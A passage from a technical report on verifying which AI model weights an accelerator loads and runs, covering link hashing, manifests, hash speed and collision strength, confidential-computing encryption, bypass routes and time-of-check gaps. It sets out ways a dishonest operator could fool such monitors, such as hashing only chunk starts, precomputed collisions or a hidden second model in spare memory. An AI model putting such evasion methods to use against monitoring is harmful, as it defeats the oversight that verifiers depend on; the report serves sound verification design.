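A monitor that cut the stream this way could recognise most of a model despite padding or a different order of tensors. The 140 GB would give about 2.1 million chunks and 68 MB of hashes, which is still manageable. But the method fails when a tensor's columns are split across chips, because the resulting 2 KiB pieces are much shorter than the chunks.

### Making the hashes comparable

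One remedy is to agree on a fixed loading format. Every program would have to send the tensors in the same order, with the same padding, and the reference list would contain the root of that exact stream. Each accelerator receives its own stream, so a model that operators may run on one, two, four or eight chips would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 entries. It would need another set of entries for each additional number format or compression method. The monitor could remain very simple because it would not have to identify tensors. But operators would have to change their serving software and give up some optimisations, and the agreement would have to be updated whenever a new model design needed a new layout.

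Hashing each tensor separately would let a monitor on the link accept the tensors in any order. It would also make related models easier to list, because variants can share the hashes of the parts they have in common, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes. But the stream does not show where a tensor starts and ends, so the monitor would need that information from the host. The list would still need entries for every way of splitting a tensor, because half a tensor has a different hash from a whole one. *Sentry* (2025), a system that checks models on the GPU itself, supports both whole-model and per-layer hashing. In one mode it copies all layers into a single block of memory and computes one hash for the model. In the other it hashes each layer separately and combines the results, returning a hash for every layer and one for the model. Sigstore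 mentions tensors as a possible unit for its manifests but so far supports only files and sections of files.

In the third option, the monitor stays simple and the prover explains the hashes in a manifest like the one Cankaya proposes for network taps. Without a manifest, the verifier could only demand long intervals of hashes and hope that they contained complete files. For a model load, the prover might claim in the manifest that hashes 1 to 33,400 cover the approved model M, loaded on one chip in the order of its layers. Someone with the weights can check this claim by arranging them as the manifest describes, hashing the result and comparing it with the monitor's hashes. The verifier can do this alone for a public model, and the auditing room can do it for a secret one.

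The manifest seems the most practical of the three, because operators can keep their software and only have to describe its behaviour. Once the auditing room has confirmed that a root belongs to model M in a particular layout, that root can go on the reference list, and later loads will match it directly. An operator who runs the same model in the same way on thousands of servers would need only one such check for each chip position in the layout, provided the software always loads the weights in the same order.

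The parties would have to limit what a manifest may describe. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a model with 70 billion weights contains most of the common ones many times. If a prover could rearrange individual weights, it could build a close copy of another model of the same size from an approved model's weights. Real layouts follow short rules, such as "divide the columns among eight chips". The parties could agree on a list of those rules and reject any manifest that needs others. They should also require the manifest to account for every byte in the interval, including code and prompts. Otherwise a prover could load an approved model and then send a second one.

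### Hashing at the speed of the link

A record with gaps is of little use, so the monitor has to keep up with the fastest transfer the prover can make. On a PCIe 5.0 link, that is 512 gigabits per second. The closest published measurements come from Amodo Design, which tested hashing for network links of 400 gigabits per second.

The tests ran on a server with a 32-core, 64-thread AMD processor. In the first test, the data was already in memory. The fastest function, a version of SipHash with a 128-bit output, exceeded 400 gigabits per second at every packet size, while BLAKE3 did so only for inputs above about 4 KiB. In the second test, another machine sent packets over a 400-gigabit cable, and the server had to receive them, strip the headers and hash the contents. This was much harder with small packets, since a full link can carry up to 595 million of them per second.

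| Packet size | Functions that kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | None |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash from 48 threads; AES-GMAC by 63 threads |
| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC from 16 threads; SipHash from 32 threads |
| 9,000 bytes | SipHash, AES-GMAC and BLAKE3 |

At 64 bytes, the sending machine could not fill the link either, so that result is weak evidence about the upper limit. For 512 bytes, Amodo Design thinks a server with 64 physical cores might be enough.

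Small packets may matter less for weights than the table suggests. PCIe also uses small packets, often with a few hundred bytes of data each, but a monitor can join them into 4 MiB chunks before hashing, a size at which BLAKE3 would perform best. Receiving and sorting the packets would still take roughly a full server per link, so a machine with eight accelerators would need eight monitoring servers. Amodo Design itself doubts that this is acceptable for a scheme that has to cover more than 10,000 links.

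The engineers had hoped to use a cheaper device, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. Its 16 cores were too slow for any of the functions. The card also has a dedicated circuit for AES-GCM, an encryption standard that includes the GMAC function, but this levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second whatever the packet size. The bottleneck was the card's memory, because each packet had to travel from memory to the circuit and back, which doubled the memory traffic. NVIDIA advertises 400 gigabits per second for a mode that avoids these trips, but in that mode the software receives only the result of each packet's check, not the hash.

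An FPGA could be a better fit. Cankaya estimates that one SHA-3 circuit can hash about 34 gigabits per second and takes up 5,500 of the chip's basic logic elements. Twelve circuits would handle about 410 gigabits per second and take up 66,000 elements, or 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. Reading the packet headers would add 5 to 10 percent, bringing the total to less than a quarter of the chip. By the same arithmetic, a PCIe 5.0 link would need 16 circuits, or 17 percent of the chip, not counting packet processing. The estimate relies on published results for separate components, and Amodo Design lists an FPGA prototype as future work.

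The monitor cuts the data into chunks and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, so twelve or sixteen circuits can each hash a different chunk at the same time. SHA-3 processes a message from beginning to end, so a single hash of all 140 GB would have to go through one circuit and take 33 seconds, while the transfer could take as little as 2.2 seconds. Larger chunks need more memory. Sixteen 4 MiB chunks take up 64 MiB, more than such an FPGA holds, so the designer would have to add memory chips or use smaller chunks.

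### Checksums, short hashes and secret keys

Checksums such as CRC32 make high speeds easier to reach than stronger functions do, but they are easy to forge. Flipping a given bit always changes the checksum in the same way, regardless of the other data. A prover who can freely choose just four bytes can therefore restore the original value by solving 32 simple equations to find which bits to flip.

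Shorter cryptographic hashes would save storage. To find out how short they can be, Amodo Design uses the birthday bound, named after the surprisingly small group in which two people are likely to share a birthday. If a hash has N possible values, the first accidental match comes on average after about

√(π × N ÷ 2) hashes.

With a 64-bit hash, the first collision (two different packets with the same hash) is expected after about 5.4 billion packets. A 400-gigabit link full of the smallest packets would carry that many in nine seconds. With a 128-bit hash, the expected number is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ packets, which would take about 1,200 years. Amodo Design therefore sets 128 bits as the minimum.

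That rules out accidental matches, but a prover can search for a match much faster than a link delivers packets. Cankaya and colleagues assume, in a different calculation, that one specialised chip can compute 200 trillion hashes per second, and that a chip for longer inputs might compute a tenth or a hundredth as many. At the full rate, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ attempts take 32 hours, and at a hundredth of it they take a little over four months. The prover would then have two chunks with the same 128-bit hash, and could put one in the model it submits for approval and load the other later. Matching a chunk that someone else has already fixed would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which nobody can perform, but the prover will often be the developer who submits the model and can therefore choose both chunks. A 256-bit hash prevents both attacks and adds only 16 bytes per chunk, about half a megabyte for the whole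 example.

SipHash and GMAC, the fastest functions in the benchmark, differ from ordinary hashes in that they combine the data with a secret key. Only someone who has the key can compute or check the result, called a tag. If the verifier's monitor holds the key, the prover cannot compute tags to search for two chunks with the same tag, so 128 bits is long enough. Amodo Design adds that a valid tag can only have come from the verifier's hardware, which makes records harder to forge.

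The secret key makes it much harder to recognise a model. The tags depend on the key, so nobody can publish a reference list of them. Computing an approved model's tag takes both the key and the weights, but the arrangement is meant to keep the weights from the verifier and the key from the prover. The prover could also no longer check the tap's output by recomputing it. Neither function protects against a person who knows the key, so a dishonest verifier could invent data to fit a recorded tag. GMAC also needs a fresh number for every message, so the same weights would get a different tag at each load. If the monitor reused the number to avoid this, a prover who saw the tags could work out enough of the key to forge new ones.

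Keyed functions could still work for a monitor that only records traffic for later audits. The auditing room would receive the key and the data, check the tags, and then compute ordinary hashes to compare with the reference list. A monitor that must recognise a model by itself needs an unkeyed function, such as SHA-3 or BLAKE3.

### Hashing only the start of each chunk

Xu and colleagues saved far more time by hashing almost none of the data. Their system, Gleam, runs a program on one computer and forwards its GPU commands to another. Loading a language model with 8 billion parameters took 152 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, compared with about 2 seconds directly on the machine with the GPU. Most of the 152 seconds went into sending weights that the GPU machine had often received before, so Xu and colleagues wanted that machine to keep a copy.

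Gleam faces much the same problem as a monitor on the host link. It can observe commands to reserve device memory and copy data there, but the commands don't show whether the data is weights, prompts or other temporary data. Gleam therefore records everything that a program copies into a block of memory. When the program releases the block, Gleam compares the block's contents with the record. If nothing has changed, it treats the data as weights. It identified more than 93 percent of the weights in six of the seven programs and 67 percent in the seventh, an image generator.

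On later runs, the sending computer hashes the first 1,024 bits of each piece before copying it, using MD5, an older hash function. If the other machine already has a piece with that hash, the sender transmits only the hash and the size. Hashing all the pieces of a 3-billion-parameter model took 5 milliseconds. Loading time for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 152 seconds to 9. The researchers found no two pieces longer than 1,024 bits with the same hash, which they attribute to natural differences between a model's layers.

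This is good enough for a cache, where the owners of both computers want the right answer, but a prover might gain a great deal from a false match. At 2 bytes per weight, the first 1,024 bits of a chunk hold 64 weights, while the whole 4 MiB chunk holds about 2.1 million. The prover could copy the first 64 weights of each chunk from the approved model and take the rest from a forbidden one. Every hash would match, and only 0.003 percent of the forbidden model's weights across the 140 GB would change, probably with little effect on its answers. MD5 adds a second weakness, because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash.

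A monitor could hash short stretches of the weights at random positions that the prover cannot predict. This would show if the whole model had been replaced, but it could easily miss a change to a few thousand weights. The monitor has to hash every byte to rule out small changes as well.

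## Encrypted links and other routes into device memory

A monitor that hashes every byte on the host link gives a complete record of the weights loaded only if it can read the data crossing the link and no weights reach device memory by another route. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the link, so the monitor cannot read the data. Even without encryption, weights often bypass the host link, because accelerators can also receive data from one another, from network cards and from drives.

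### How a host and a GPU encrypt their link

Confidential computing lets a customer use someone else's computer without the owner being able to read the customer's data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole operating system and whose memory the CPU encrypts. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The protection has to cover the host link, because anyone who records an unencrypted link can copy the model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that reconstructed AI models from memory and PCIe traffic. A verifier's monitor would record the same traffic at the same place, so the encryption would also prevent the monitor from reading it.

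NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu and colleagues pieced the system together from its patents, the open parts of its drivers and experiments on an H100. Loading a model goes roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running in the virtual machine, and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret.
2. Both sides derive a set of keys from it. An H100 uses 44, of which 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move large amounts of data.
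3. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and checks it against NVIDIA's certificates and list of approved hashes.
4. The host software encrypts the weights and puts the result in a staging buffer, a part of host memory that the GPU can read.
5. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it and stores it in device memory.

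The software that copies weights is partly closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of steps 4 and 5. Later measurements support their inferences. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to its host and counted 8.44 GiB going through the host's decryption software. The weights are encrypted only in transit and are readable in device memory, because the chip has to compute with them.

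The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the data with a random-looking stream computed from a key and a counter. Each session has new keys, and the counter goes up with every transfer. The same 140 GB of weights therefore crosses the link as different bytes at each load, and the hash of those bytes matches nothing on the reference list. The monitor can still record when the load happened and roughly how large it was, but it can't distinguish an approved model from any other model of that size.

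### Ways to identify encrypted weights

The parties could agree to leave the link unencrypted. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that most frontier AI work still ran on unencrypted internal networks, and that accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD and others did not encrypt chip-to-chip links. But customers who choose confidential computing to protect their data from the operator would lose that protection. Cankaya suggests that taps could replace it by recording any attempt to send customers' data out of the building. Those records would help expose a theft afterwards but would not prevent it.

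If the parties want to keep the encryption, they could make the monitor an endpoint of the encrypted link. Petrie and Aarne design their interlock this way. Each guarantee processor creates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the devices that may receive its data, and sends it to them. The receiving interlock can then decrypt the weights, hash them and pass them to the accelerator inside the same enclosure. The prover has to trust the interlock with unencrypted weights, and the verifier has to trust that nobody has opened the enclosure. Since each sender uses one key for all its receivers, an attacker who breaks into one device could read or forge messages from every sender that device receives data from.

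Cankaya mentions a variant that uses an active tap to decrypt the traffic in the middle of the link and encrypt it again, but expects it to be complicated and to slow the link somewhat. The tap would also fail the check in step 3 on NVIDIA's system, unless NVIDIA certified it or the prover changed its software to accept it.

The prover could also save the session keys for a later audit. Cankaya considers this workable for ordinary encryption, where the operator has the keys anyway, but very difficult with a TEE, which hides them from the operator. The difficulty with a TEE depends on who controls the virtual machine. A cloud company can't get the keys of a customer's virtual machine, but a developer that runs its own models in its own virtual machine can probably get its own keys, since Gu and colleagues observed keys from inside a virtual machine by intercepting calls to OpenSSL, the encryption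 library that NVIDIA's software uses.

The monitor would then hash the encrypted traffic, and the prover would save the keys and counter values. In an audit, the prover brings these and the weights to the auditing room, where the weights are encrypted again and the hashes compared. The same weights, key and counter always give the same encrypted bytes, so the prover does not have to keep a separate 140 GB copy of every load. The 32 copy-engine keys take up about 1 KB, at 32 bytes each. A false key would not help a dishonest prover, because decrypting the recorded traffic with it would produce noise instead of an approved model.

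With saved keys, neither side has to trust a chip maker's attestation, which makes this option attractive for rival governments. The prover only has to trust the auditing room, as in any other audit. However, no two loads have the same hash, so the monitor alone can no longer identify a model. The verifier has to audit every load or a random sample, and would have to count a load as a violation if the prover says it has lost the keys.

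The TEE could also hash the weights before encrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a TEE on the CPU that decrypts the stored weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. Between those two steps, a program in the TEE can hash the decrypted weights, and the TEE can sign the result together with a hash of the program. The commercial products that measure weights in software already work similarly. As with those products, the verifier has to trust the chip makers and believe that the prover can't break a TEE in a machine the prover owns. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and note that an attacker who gets into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

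In a second arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the host forwards encrypted weights that only the accelerator can decrypt. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues built such a system for a chip from the British company Graphcore (*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, 2023). The chip's circuits decrypt data at the full speed of PCIe, and the design slowed standard training tasks by less than 5 percent. No program on the host could hash the decrypted weights, so the accelerator would have to do it. However, if the owner encrypted the weights once and sent the same encrypted file at every load, a monitor could recognise that file by its hash after an auditor had confirmed which model it contained.

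### What the encryption costs

An interlock that encrypts and decrypts everything on the link would need surprisingly little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES with a 256-bit key takes about 50 operations per byte, from 14 rounds of roughly four operations each. The check against tampering adds half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. With 128 GB per second on the PCIe link, counting both directions, the share is

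128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5 percent.

The printed formula for PCIe uses 3,000 GB per second, the speed of the chip's memory, instead of 128. That would give 11 percent, but the stated result of 0.5 percent is correct for PCIe. By the same method, encrypting the 900 GB per second that an H100 exchanges with other GPUs would take about 3 percent. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could encrypt more efficiently.

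Current systems lose much more speed than this suggests, because the host encrypts in software. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second from the host to a B200 in confidential mode. At that rate 140 GB takes 14 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds at the 51.6 GB per second they measured without encryption. Only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Starting more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports 15 GB per second on a B300, achieved by using ordinary host memory instead of the "pinned" memory that programmers normally reserve for fast transfers. Operators face this delay mainly at startup.

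### Routes that avoid the monitor

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between its chips. On an H100, it is about seven times as fast as a PCIe 5.0 link. If an operator loads a model onto one of eight GPUs and copies it to the other seven over NVLink, only the first GPU's monitor, of the eight host-link monitors, records the load.

Network cards and drives can also write directly into device memory, without using the host's CPU or memory. These transfers still travel over PCIe, but a monitor records them only if it is on their path. Many servers have a PCIe switch that connects the CPU, the network card and the accelerator. A monitor between the CPU and the switch would miss data sent from the card to the accelerator, while one at the accelerator's own PCIe connector would record it.

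NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers from network cards. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data has to go through host memory and then over the encrypted channel. Weights from the network therefore have to use the host link, but the monitor can't read them because they are encrypted. Turning encryption off lets the monitor read the host link, but the weights might then bypass it.

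Finally, the weights may already be in device memory. The 52 GB that the 140 GB model leaves free on an MI300X could hold a second model with 26 billion parameters. If an operator loaded that model before the verifier installed the monitor, or an earlier job left it there, no monitor on any link would record it. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver erases memory that programs release. But software under the prover's control gives the erase command, and Gu and colleagues found that the signal reporting its completion is not protected against tampering. The verifier needs to know that the memory is empty when the monitor starts recording, so it has to control the wipe itself.

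### Which monitors cover which routes

Accelerators that share NVLink can exchange weights freely, so it makes sense to treat them as one group and monitor every connection into it. In a server with eight GPUs, monitors at all eight PCIe connectors would record everything arriving from the host, the network cards and the drives. Copies over NVLink would then matter much less, because the weights must have entered the group through a monitored connector first. The attestation would cover the whole server and could not show which GPU held the model.

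| Position of the monitor | Weights from host memory | Weights written directly by a network card or drive | Weights from another accelerator over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the CPU and the PCIe switch | Yes | No | No |
| At one accelerator's PCIe connector | Yes | Yes | No |
| At the PCIe connectors of all accelerators that share NVLink | Yes | Yes | Yes, when they enter the group |
| Interlock on all of an accelerator's connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
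| Storage-network tap | Only while the host reads them from network storage | Only from network storage | No |
| Tap at the edge of the data centre | Only when the file arrives from outside | Only when the file arrives from outside | No |

Cankaya also considers taps on the fibre links between racks, which carry data between accelerators in different parts of a data centre. These links carry too much traffic to hash in full, so the proposed tap would select links at random and record about 0.01 percent of the traffic. On average it would catch 14 MB of a 140 GB transfer, and it could easily miss the transfer altogether. Cankaya warns that a developer could complete a whole frontier training run inside a single Google pod, which can directly connect more than 9,000 accelerators, without any data crossing a tap between pods.

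Monitoring the links inside a group is harder because they are usually copper, which is cheaper than fibre over distances of up to three to five metres. Fast copper links have no equivalent of the passive splitter used on fibre. The newest ones send 224 gigabits per second over each lane, using four voltage levels, and the signal can lose up to 45 decibels, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. A tap has to reconstruct the signal with the same kind of elaborate processing as the receiver.

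Cankaya describes two ways to give a monitor access to traffic between GPUs. The maker of the switch chips that connect the GPUs could add an output that copies part of the traffic. This would not delay the original data, but it would require new silicon. Or the operator could insert retimers, chips that clean up and resend a signal partway along a cable. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and their makers would have to add an output for the monitor. Both approaches need a manufacturer's help, and Cankaya estimates that production could not begin for at least a year.

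### NVIDIA's systems in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA has extended encryption to more links with each generation. The table shows what happens when an operator turns confidential mode on.

| Generation | Host link | Links between GPUs | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | PCIe, encrypted | NVLink, readable | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | PCIe, encrypted | NVLink, encrypted | 8 GPUs |
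| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVLink chip-to-chip, encrypted | NVLink, encrypted | 72 GPUs |

Operators have less and less reason to leave NVIDIA's confidential computing mode off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that the mode reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent in a test of a large language model on B300s. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

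A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually eliminate the slow staging buffers by letting a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues report that Linux received its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid found in June that the hardware and driver support they needed was not yet shipping for their B200 system. TDISP would make verification harder because network cards could again write directly to GPUs in confidential mode. Trusted components in the CPU and GPU, not the ordinary driver, would also set up the encrypted channel, so a prover might no longer be able to save the keys.

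Monitoring the host link is even harder on Vera Rubin. According to VentureBeat, it is the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, encrypting every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* puts each CPU's chip-to-chip link at 1.8 TB per second. If that figure counts both directions, as is usual, weights could cross the link at 900 GB per second, about fourteen times the speed of PCIe 5.0. A separate monitor would have to hash data at that rate on a link between neighbouring chips, where there is no cable to tap. The verifier would probably have to record what enters the rack as a whole, or rely on hashes computed inside NVIDIA's TEE.

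## What a matching fingerprint proves about the model that runs

Suppose the host link is unencrypted, the monitor covers every route into accelerator 7, and at 09:00 it records 140 GB of weights whose fingerprint is on the reference list. The verifier can then be confident of one statement:

*These bytes crossed this link to accelerator 7 at 09:00.*

An agreement about AI models would usually depend on a different one:

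*These weights produced the answer that a user received at 15:00.*

Some current systems largely assume that the model they loaded is the model that runs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a service that hashes its weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in the signed statement for every later answer. This is reasonable if something else guarantees that the service keeps using the same weights, but a monitor on the link does not guarantee that.

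### Four assumptions

To get from the first statement to the second, the verifier has to assume that:

1. The accelerator kept the bytes. A program on the chip could receive 140 GB and write each chunk over the previous one, using only a few megabytes of memory. The weights would cross the link in the same way.
2. Device memory held no other model that could have produced the answer.
3. The weights stayed the same from 09:00 to 15:00. The chip can write to its own memory as easily as it reads from it, so a program could, for example, train the model further without any new weights crossing the link.
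4. The program used these weights, and used them as the approved model requires. A program could leave the approved model untouched in memory and run something else, or skip half of its layers.

With proof that the approved weights were in device memory at 15:00, a verifier would no longer have to assume that the chip kept them and that nobody changed them. The verifier still wouldn't know whether there was a second model and, if so, which of the two the program used.

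Measuring the chip's electricity use cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret work a prover could run alongside the declared work if the verifier has a power meter that the prover cannot tamper with. Because of this limit, its analysis has to assume that the declared work ran.

### The gap between check and use

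Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem: an attacker changes something after it is checked but before it is used. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. If the operator checks each sensor's software once a day, an attacker can install a program that reports false readings and restore the original just before the check. The attacker does not need to know the schedule, because the malicious program can erase itself when it detects the request for a check.

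*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that the problem is especially common when a device copies code from slow storage into fast memory, since an attacker can alter the copy after loading and before it runs. Likewise, if the host's CPU hashes a model's weights and then sends them to the GPU, someone could change them on the way. This is one reason *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes hashing them on the GPU. A monitor on the link also removes this risk, because it hashes the bytes that actually go to the chip. However, the weights could still be changed between arrival and use, a period that can last for weeks.

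A new signature doesn't make the fingerprint more recent. Verifiers often send a device a nonce, an unpredictable number that the device must include in its signed reply, so that it cannot reuse an old reply. If the verifier sends a nonce at 15:00, the monitor can sign it together with fingerprint F, which it computed at 09:00. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, warn that a fresh nonce requires a new signature but not new measurements.

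A measurement can go out of date immediately after a device produces it, because the device's state may change. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general framework for attestation, allows for this and aims only to keep the evidence recent enough for whoever relies on it. Evidence about weights would have to be very recent, because an MI300X at its peak memory speed could read and rewrite all 140 GB in about 53 milliseconds.

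De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues solve the problem for very small processors, with a few kilobytes of memory, by adding hardware that records when the program memory last changed. The next check also shows how long the current program has been there. The same idea could suit AI accelerators, because an operator who is only serving a model doesn't need to change its weights. But the chip's manufacturer would have to build in the recorder, and the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer.

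### Measuring at start-up and measuring during use

Asad and Grunseid describe the attestation that data centres use today as covering the software loaded at launch. Any conclusion about what happens later depends on how that software behaves. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), for example, the measured software includes a list of expected file hashes. At start-up, a loader checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against this list before it lets the serving program, vLLM, load the model. A user who trusts the hardware and knows that the rest of the software never replaces the weights can conclude that the same model is still loaded hours later. That conclusion no longer follows if an attacker takes control of the program after launch, even though the start-up measurement stays the same.

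Run-time attestation provides evidence of what a program does while it runs. On small devices, it can check the order in which a program carries out its instructions, which may reveal an attack that misuses existing code without changing it. On an accelerator, comparable evidence would show which kernels ran and which parts of memory they read. A link monitor provides only some of this evidence, because it records continuously and captures new code as it arrives but can't observe what the code does.

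### What determines the contents of the chip

The record from the link is still more useful than the four assumptions might suggest. Let S₀ be everything in the chip's memory at the start, and Sₜ everything in it after t steps. Let Iₜ be the data that arrives during step t, including program code, and Rₜ any randomness in that step. The hardware determines a rule f such that

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Iₜ, Rₜ).

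Applying the rule again and again, back to the start, gives

Sₜ = F(S₀; I₁, …, Iₜ; R₁, …, Rₜ).

A matching fingerprint identifies the weights sent to the chip, but these are only part of its input, so they don't determine its state. Similarly, if you know only that someone entered a 5 on a pocket calculator this morning, the display could now show any number. If you also know that they cleared the calculator first, and that the only keys pressed since are 5, +, 2 and =, it must show 7. A verifier can determine an accelerator's state in the same way if it knows the starting state, has a record of all inputs, and the arithmetic gives the same result every time.

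For the starting state, Petrie and Aarne suggest switching the accelerator off long enough for its memory to lose its contents. This would not erase firmware in permanent storage, and they warn that the chip's work is hard to check if the chip has any internal state that the verifier cannot access or trust.

The record of inputs must include code, commands and prompts as well as weights. This adds little data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. For the six hours in the example, this comes to

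10 × 1 KB × 21,600 seconds = 216 MB,

compared with 140 GB of weights. A busy language model may run kernels far more often, but it mostly repeats the same few.

Reproducible arithmetic may seem the hardest condition to meet, because GPUs often give slightly different results for the same calculation. The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A GPU divides long sums among many circuits, and the order of the additions depends on how it divides them.

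In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that this order is rarely random. Repeated runs with the same model and inputs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as five things stayed the same: the GPU type, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). Two different cards of the same type also gave identical results. The only true randomness came from certain kernels for compressed models, in which circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Using a different kernel made the results repeatable for one such model, Qwen 3 8B. Of the five conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is in service, so the operator would have to record one extra number each time the model runs. Language models also choose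 some words at random, but the software usually computes these choices from a starting number, or seed, which the operator can record too.

If all these conditions hold, only one state is possible at 15:00. Any weights in the chip must have arrived in the recorded data or been produced from it by recorded code. A prover who runs an unapproved model therefore leaves evidence in the record, even if the model never crossed the link as a file. Cankaya describes network taps as capturing flow and memory probes as capturing state. The equation connects the two, because a known starting state and a complete record of the flow determine the later state.

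But the verifier has only hashes of the inputs, so it does not know that state. The prover must supply the inputs themselves, and someone must work out what the code did with them. Reading the code may not be enough, because no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. Petrie and Aarne mention this limit but are unsure how much it matters for AI. Rerunning the code on the recorded inputs avoids the problem. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes an interlock that records commitments to all traffic. The verifier sometimes picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well, so nobody needs to examine the chip's memory.

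### Room for a second model

The approved model leaves 52 GB of device memory free, enough for another 26 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. A prover could therefore load the approved model at 09:00, leave it unchanged, and still answer the user at 15:00 with a second, smaller model. Checking that the approved weights are intact in memory would not reveal this. If the prover overwrites the approved weights after loading them, it can use all 192 GB, enough for 96 billion parameters.

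These are upper limits, because a model also needs memory for working data. Most of this is the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in the conversations the model is handling. A model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 MB per token, so 52 GB has room for about 159,000 tokens. A hidden model with 20 billion parameters would take up 40 GB, leaving room for about 37,000 tokens. The approved model could then serve fewer users at once, which a verifier might notice. But low output has many innocent causes, and a prover who answers users with the hidden model doesn't need a cache for the approved one.

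Speed could also hint at which model is running. The chip needs at least 26 milliseconds to read 140 GB from its memory, but only about 10 milliseconds to read 52 GB, so the smaller model could produce tokens more than twice as fast. The prover could hide the difference by adding a delay.

A verifier who has seen only an approved load therefore knows very little about which model gave the answer. The verifier also needs to know that the memory was empty beforehand and how much other data has arrived since. Suppose the chip started empty and received the approved weights, followed by only 300 MB of code and prompts. The prover can't have loaded an unrelated model of 26 billion parameters as an ordinary file, because that would have added 52 GB to the traffic, which takes at least 0.8 seconds at the link's full speed. That leaves only models that the chip could make from the approved weights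 and those 300 MB, for example by further training.

### Mistakes, crude substitution and later tests

A fingerprint is most informative about an operator who isn't trying to cheat. Ordinary serving software keeps the weights it loads, leaves them unchanged and uses them to answer requests, so all four assumptions normally hold. If someone accidentally loads an old version or a damaged file, the fingerprint will not match, and the operator can correct the mistake before users get any answers. The monitor also catches crude substitution, such as loading a cheaper model's file in place of the approved one. To get past the monitor, a company would need special software to hide the other model, and the engineers who wrote and ran it would know about it.

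A failed match does not prove cheating, because a software update may have changed the order in which the weights load, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a prover who could blame every anomaly on a malfunction would have less reason to obey the rules. The parties would need to test the system for common false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate any other failed match.

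The fingerprint is useful against a deliberate cheater mainly because it commits the prover to specific weights. Suppose the prover claims that the approved model answered every request on accelerator 7 that day. The verifier can later choose the answer given at 15:00 and have it recomputed from weights that match fingerprint F. If a hidden model wrote that answer, the prover can't use the hidden model's weights because they don't match F, and the approved weights will probably produce a different answer. Shavit (2023) proposes a similar test for training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save copies of the weights in their memory, and the developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights.

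A prover who cheats only when it expects not to be caught has no reason to do so if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. Even a small number of checks can make detection likely. If a fraction p of the answers came from the wrong model, and the verifier checks n answers at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

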